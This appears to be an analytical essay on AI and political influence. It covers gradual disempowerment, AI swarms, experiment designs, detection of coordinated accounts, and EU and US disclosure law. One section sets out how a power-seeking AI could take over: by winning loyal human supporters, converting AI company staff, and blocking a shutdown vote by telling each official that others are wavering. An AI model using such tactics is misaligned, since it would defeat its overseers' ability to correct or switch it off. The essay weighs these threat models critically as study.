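This scenario is hypothetical, and its conclusion depends on how complete the automation is. If only three of the ten units are machines, the president still needs at least three commanders, and their expectations about each other still matter. The president would also need people's cooperation earlier, when engineers build the machines, officials buy them and legislators decide who may give them orders. Influence would then matter most in those decisions, and the people to influence might number a few hundred.

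*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens could lose influence over their governments without anyone plotting to take power. In its account, governments serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and run the courts. As AI takes over this work, governments have less reason to care what people want, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The same pressures apply to the economy and culture, and companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence the state.

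A strike would put less pressure on a government that depended less on its people's work. Suppose taxes on people's work provide 80% of a government's revenue. If half of all workers stop working, the government loses 40% of its revenue. If AI has reduced the share from work to 10%, the same strike costs it only 5%. In the earlier formula, p falls because the strike is less likely to succeed, and AI policing can also raise C.

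Some evidence supports part of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But those states still need human soldiers and police, so the rest of the argument, about what would happen if a government needed almost nobody, is a forecast.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes the forecast for treating people as onlookers. New technologies have repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812 to the Hollywood writers who struck partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects that AI could produce opposing political blocs, one of people whose income depends on it and one of people it has displaced. Conflict between them could slow or reverse automation, or send countries in different directions.

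Jedlička is probably right that people won't accept all this quietly. But their resistance can fail, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike or a soldier's refusal is most powerful while the economy and the army still depend on people. So even if automation eventually makes mass influence unimportant, it could make influence *more* important in the years before, because anyone who wants a fully automated state has to keep its opponents from organizing while they still can.

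### An AI system that wants power

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Until machines can run power stations and chip factories without people, the system needs people to keep running them and not to shut it down. Some people who think about AI risk argue that an AI only slightly more persuasive than a human could take over. Lenin and Hitler gained control of large countries with human abilities. An AI could support many ambitious people at once, drop the ones who fail, and wait for a crisis. Some users are already so attached to chatbots that they damage their own lives. Staff at an AI company would be especially useful converts, because the company's models write other people's software and talk to hundreds of millions of users.

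AI has beaten elite debaters, so by one measure slightly superhuman persuasion already exists, and no takeover has followed. Shifting someone's view of a policy by a few points is very different from getting an engineer to betray her employer. The claim that persuasion could enable a takeover therefore has to be about winning people's lasting loyalty, even when that loyalty puts them at risk, and the experiments didn't test that.

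The historical comparison has problems too. For every Lenin, many equally ambitious people failed, and nobody knows how much of the difference was skill. An AI that supported a hundred candidates would depend less on luck, but each candidate could expose the plan. Societies also react to threats, and would probably react faster to a strange new movement whose members all took advice from the same AI. AI has now been more persuasive than humans, which weakens the common counterargument that evolution has already made humans about as persuasive as possible.

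An AI that had won people over but still needed them might convince them it was safe and encourage them to build robots faster. Its takeover would then depend on automation as well as persuasion. A human coup could be another route. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one comment argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily have other people keep it under control at the same time. A misaligned system might then take power for itself.

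Dividing or discouraging opponents may be much easier than winning supporters. Suppose ten officials can shut down a widely used AI system if at least seven of them vote to do so. All ten think it is dangerous, but a failed vote could end their careers, so each votes yes only if the others seem likely to. If each has a 90% chance of voting yes, independently of the others, the shutdown passes 99% of the time. If doubts about their colleagues reduce that chance to 60%, the shutdown passes only 38% of the time. The AI could create those doubts without persuading anyone that it is safe, by telling each official, perhaps truthfully, that some of the others are wavering.

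Yeltsin's success against the Soviet plotters shows that people can beat a stronger opponent this way, but no AI is known to have done it. The method can delay a shutdown, but it can't by itself give the AI an army or a factory, and officials who discovered what the AI was doing would have a new reason to act together. It also fails if one person has the authority to switch the system off and is willing to use it, because that person doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do. It would be most effective against safeguards in which several companies or governments each wait for the others to move first.

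## Tests and safeguards for influence that is not persuasion

Suppose a false message tells the hill town's 3,000 discontented residents that the organizers have called off Saturday's march. Researchers who surveyed opinions of the government before and after would find no change, even if the message kept all 3,000 at home. They would also miss the effect of a true message that got all 3,000 to the square.

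Recording what each person does is better, but it can still give a misleading picture of what happens to a group. Suppose a plan needs at least six of ten people to take part, and each decides independently. A message that raises each person's chance of taking part by 15 percentage points, from 50% to 65%, raises the plan's chance of success from 38% to 75%. If the same 15-point increase is from 10% to 25%, the plan still fails 98% of the time.

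Influence can also spread to people who never saw the message, as may have happened with radio in Rwanda. An experiment that randomizes individuals within one town would then underestimate the effect, because the control group would have been affected too. Researchers can avoid this by randomizing whole towns, workplaces or chat groups.

### What to measure

| Mechanism | What to ask | What to record |
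|---|---|---|
| Display of strength | How likely is the government to punish protesters, and to survive a large protest? | Whether people take a small real risk, such as signing a petition under their own name |
| Common knowledge | How many others will take part, and how many do the others expect? | Whether the group reaches the number it needs |
| Synthetic consensus | What share of the public agrees, and how many separate people wrote these messages? | Whether people speak up, or officials change a decision |
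| Group loyalty | Is the claim true, with a payment for the right answer? | Whether people share it in public but not in private |
| Mobilization | How much did you support the cause beforehand? | Action by people who already supported it |
| Demobilization | Did you plan to act, and do you know when and where? | Whether people who had planned to act did so, from official records if possible |

Leaving out one of these questions can make a result hard to interpret, as in Huang's propaganda experiment, which had no question about how strong people thought the government was.

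Asking participants what they expect other people to do can also change what they do themselves. Someone who has just estimated that nobody else will come may decide to stay at home. Half of the participants should therefore act first and answer the questions about other people afterwards.

Schroeder and colleagues want AI companies to submit their models to standardized persuasion "stress-tests". If these tests measured only opinions, a model that was mediocre at arguing but excellent at gathering or scattering a crowd would look safe.

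### An experiment with private and public messages

One online experiment could separate several of these mechanisms. Researchers would recruit people who support a real charity, ask their views of it a week beforehand, and put them in groups of ten strangers. Each person gets £2 and decides, without seeing the others' choices, whether to keep it or pay it in. If at least six pay in, everyone who paid gets £4 back and the charity gets £20. If fewer do, those who paid lose their £2. Someone who cares only about the money should pay in if they think the chance of reaching six is above 50%.

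Before choosing, participants see a message such as "Please pay in. Last month, 68 out of 100 people did." The figure would come from a real pilot. The researchers randomly assign each group to see no message or one of four versions:

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Human accounts | Three people send the message to each member separately | Three people post it in a group chat, where members can see that all ten have read it |
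| AI accounts | Three accounts labeled as AI send it to each member separately | Three accounts labeled as AI post it in the group chat |

Members of the private groups don't learn what the others received. Nobody can reply, so members of the public groups learn only what the others received.

Participants then rate the charity again, guess how many of the other nine will pay in, and guess what the others' average guess will be. They earn a small bonus for accurate guesses.

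| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| People rate the charity higher and pay in more, but don't expect more from others | Persuasion |
| People expect more others to pay in, and pay in more themselves, equally in private and public groups | Beliefs about others, without any need for common knowledge |
| The public message gets more people to pay in than the private one, and people think others expect more payers | Common knowledge |
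| More people pay in, but none of the measured beliefs change | Mobilization by a simple prompt |
| Human accounts raise expected payments more than labeled AI accounts do | Synthetic consensus, since an operator would gain by passing AI accounts off as human |
| People expect more others to pay in but don't pay in more themselves | None of these, since changing expectations wasn't enough |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference in how often groups succeed, each version needs about

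15.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.15² ≈ 174 groups

That comes to 8,700 people across the five conditions. The £4 payments and the donations would cost at most about £52,000, plus recruitment and bonuses. Testing whether going public matters more for human accounts than for AI ones would take twice as many groups, if that difference is also 15 points.

The experiment randomizes messages, not beliefs, so a change in expectations could accompany a change in payments without causing it. To test whether expectations affect payments, the researchers could quote a high figure from one pilot session to some groups and a low figure from another session to others. They could also use the low figure to test for demobilization by looking at people who had said a week earlier that they would pay in.

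A real swarm would hide that its accounts were AI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use only for science, so an extra version of the test with unlabeled AI accounts might be legal in the EU. It would still need approval from an ethics board, and the researchers would have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

Losing £2 is very different from facing the police, so the size of the effects wouldn't carry over to protests. The experiment also has no display of strength. Researchers could add one by giving another player a hidden power, strong or weak, to fine people who pay in, and letting that player buy impressive announcements.

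### Finding coordinated accounts

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously look for accounts whose behavior is too similar to be independent, and that outsiders audit the results. This would work against synthetic consensus even when every post is true, without anyone having to decide what counts as misinformation. They also suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms and giving users optional "AI shields" that label or hide posts from likely swarms.

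The biggest problem is that real movements are coordinated too. Suppose 1% of sudden bursts of political posts come from swarms, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 5% of the genuine ones. The chance that a flagged burst comes from a swarm is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

About 85% of the flagged bursts would be genuine. The river town's online group, where 3,000 people announced the same plan in one week, could easily be one of them. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, not to delete anything. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to tell users promptly when they flag an account, and to have a way to correct mistakes. They also warn that a swarm could abuse the shields by reporting its opponents as bots.

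Governments could also misuse detection. They could use tools that find coordinated accounts to identify protest organizers, or punish only the platforms that host their critics. So it seems better for independent researchers to do much of the checking. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-profits and international bodies that would publish verified reports of incidents.

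These researchers would need data from the platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data since October 2025. But Kunst and colleagues point out that the rules don't explicitly cover the data researchers most need to detect coordination: the timing of posts, the links between accounts and clusters of similar content. Platforms have also delayed or refused requests for public data. The US has no equivalent right of access.

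The hardest influence to detect is cyborg propaganda, in which real supporters post messages that an AI wrote for them. But Kunst and colleagues note that the companies behind it sell their products openly and recruit through app stores. An investigator may learn more by signing up as a volunteer than by analyzing posts.

### Proving that an account belongs to one person

If every account had to belong to a different person, nobody could run fifty thousand of them alone. Schroeder and colleagues suggest "verified-yet-anonymous" posting, where a service confirms that a distinct person is behind the account but readers see only a pseudonym. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, report that the discussion platforms Pol.is and deliberation.io already combine identity checks with pseudonyms and limit how much each user can post.

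Millions of people online have no official identification, and checking faces or fingerprints creates privacy risks. Criminals can also hijack or buy verified accounts. Dissidents face the greatest danger, because whoever checks identities may be able to link their pseudonyms to their real names. Cryptography can reduce this risk, but a government that issues the credentials could still refuse them to its critics.

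A small fee is less intrusive than an identity check. At $1 each, a swarm of 50,000 accounts would cost $50,000, which would deter a prankster but not a state. Neither measure does much to stop cyborg propaganda, because every account in it already belongs to a real person.

### Disclosing who directs supporters' posts

Kunst and colleagues would require some coordination apps to register in the way that US political action committees do. These committees raise and spend money on elections and have to report where it comes from. An app would have to register if it met three conditions:

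1. It writes, largely drafts or algorithmically selects what supporters post.
2. It ties their posts to a central plan that decides timing and targets.
3. A political actor pays it to do so.

The supporters wouldn't have to register. A union that emails its members a suggested letter would be exempt, because nobody pays it to do so. But the third condition would also exempt a wealthy organization that builds its own app. Dropping that condition and exempting groups below a certain budget might work better, though small groups would then have to keep records to show they qualify.

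Kunst and colleagues also suggest limiting how fast people can approve AI-written posts, so that they think before posting. They acknowledge that the limit could burden people who need AI to write, such as non-native speakers. It is unclear whether disclosure would make readers discount the hidden campaign or just distrust political posts in general.

Existing law covers only parts of this:

| | EU, December 2026 | US, December 2026 |
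|---|---|---|
| AI accounts that talk to people | Must disclose that they are AI | No general federal rule, though California bans deceptive undisclosed bots meant to influence votes |
| AI-written text about public affairs | Needs a label unless someone has properly reviewed it and takes responsibility | No general federal rule |
| Paid political ads online | Must show who paid, the cost and any targeting | Federal election ads must generally show who paid |
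| Unpaid supporters' own posts | Outside the advertising rules | Generally need no notice of who is behind them |

The EU's rules on AI disclosure, in Article 50 of the AI Act, took effect on August 2, 2026. Companies had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative systems already on the market. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), AI agents should also disclose whom they are acting for. This would expose a swarm of AI agents if its operator complied, but a foreign intelligence service probably wouldn't comply.

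Kunst and colleagues feared that a quick human check would be enough to avoid the label on AI-written text. The guidelines, which aren't binding, make this harder. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and has to check the facts, and a named person or organization must take responsibility, so a supporter who just taps "post" wouldn't qualify.

The labeling rules leave some gaps. They cover people who use AI on behalf of a professional organization, but not people who use it for purely personal purposes, and an app's volunteers could plausibly fall into either group. The rules also exempt short texts that communicate no real knowledge, opinions or facts. This exemption might include "See you all on Saturday!", though such messages can raise expected turnout. Labeling a post as AI-written also doesn't reveal who planned the campaign.

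The EU's political advertising rules, in full effect since October 10, 2025, come closer to revealing that. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a pilot version of a public database of online political ads opened on October 12, 2026. The rules exempt political opinions that people express in a personal capacity. But a draft of the Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) counts benefits such as free travel as payment, so an app that rewards its users might bring their posts under the rules.

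The draft also covers contractors that a party pays to make videos for its branches to post. By the same reasoning, a company that a party pays to write supporters' posts probably has to follow the rules, even if the posts carry no label because the supporters are unpaid.

These rules have already made legitimate organizing harder. Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU in autumn 2025, so small groups lost a cheap way to reach people. In *What Impact for CSOs?*, a guide for civil society groups, Calabrese (2026) describes platform policies as "where the real barrier arises".

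In the US, the First Amendment makes it hard to regulate what people post, and a law called Section 230 protects platforms from most liability for it. Kunst and colleagues therefore think disclosure of funding is the most realistic approach. The Federal Election Commission already has a test for whether an outside group's ad is coordinated with a campaign, based on who paid, what the ad contains and how the group and the campaign dealt with each other. That test wasn't designed for an app with thousands of volunteers, and the commission is gridlocked, so state laws are likely to change sooner.

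### Where fact-checks and AI labels don't help

Fact-checking corrects false beliefs, and labels on AI content correct mistakes about where the content came from. Neither has anything to correct when people haven't made those mistakes. Viewers of Trump's fighter-jet video knew it was fake. A gushing poem about Xi can remind Chinese readers who controls the media even if they don't believe it. A chatbot can openly remind supporters to march without telling them anything false.

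Fact-checks help against a false election date or a fake announcement that a march is cancelled, if they arrive in time. Labels help against cloned voices, and they can tell readers that an account isn't a person. Even when readers know this, several accounts that agree may still sway them, as agreeing AI advisers swayed Tsuchiya and Baba's participants.

Labels are also easy to remove or avoid. Kunst and colleagues note that slight rewording can destroy a text's hidden watermark, and that people can run open models that don't add one. None of these tools help much when fear or obstacles keep people at home, and legal limits on surveillance and police power would help more.

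### Checking and publishing what people think

Officials can protect themselves from fake comments by reading comments for arguments and evidence instead of counting them as votes. To learn how many people agree, they can survey a random sample of residents. A thousand AI-written letters that make the same argument would then count as one argument.

If officials do count comments, they can contact a random sample of the senders. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments and reaches 100 of the senders, 30 of whom say they wrote nothing. If the people it reached are typical, the agency can estimate that between 21% and 39% of the comments are fake. It doesn't have to publish names, but some people who fear the authorities may still stay silent if an official might call them.

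Pollsters can recruit people at random by mail, though this costs more than using an open online panel. Technical checks, such as monitoring how people type, may catch some AI respondents, but better software could imitate human typing.

Reliable figures can also protect citizens from a fake majority. Enríquez and colleagues cite a study by Braley and colleagues in which accurate charts of what others thought increased agreement across party lines and people's willingness to act collectively. Greater willingness may not lead to action, but in the Saudi experiment, accurate figures did change what husbands did.

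Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that *discovers* agreement people haven't noticed from AI that *generates* it. In discovery, thousands of people write down their views, and software finds statements that opposing groups both support. In generation, a model writes a compromise and people are asked to accept it. Discovery seems safer because anyone can check who supported which statement, while a model that writes the compromise can steer what people agree to. But AI summaries of people's views can also mislead. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that such summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model reads the comments.

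Accurate figures don't always encourage people to act, as the Hong Kong march experiment showed. Members of a small minority may give up when they learn how few they are. In a dictatorship, people may lie to the pollster, so even an honestly run survey could make the government look more popular than it is. The government could also publish invented figures, or use the real ones to decide which towns to police. In such places, independent organizations should run the surveys, publish their methods, and keep no record of who gave which answer.
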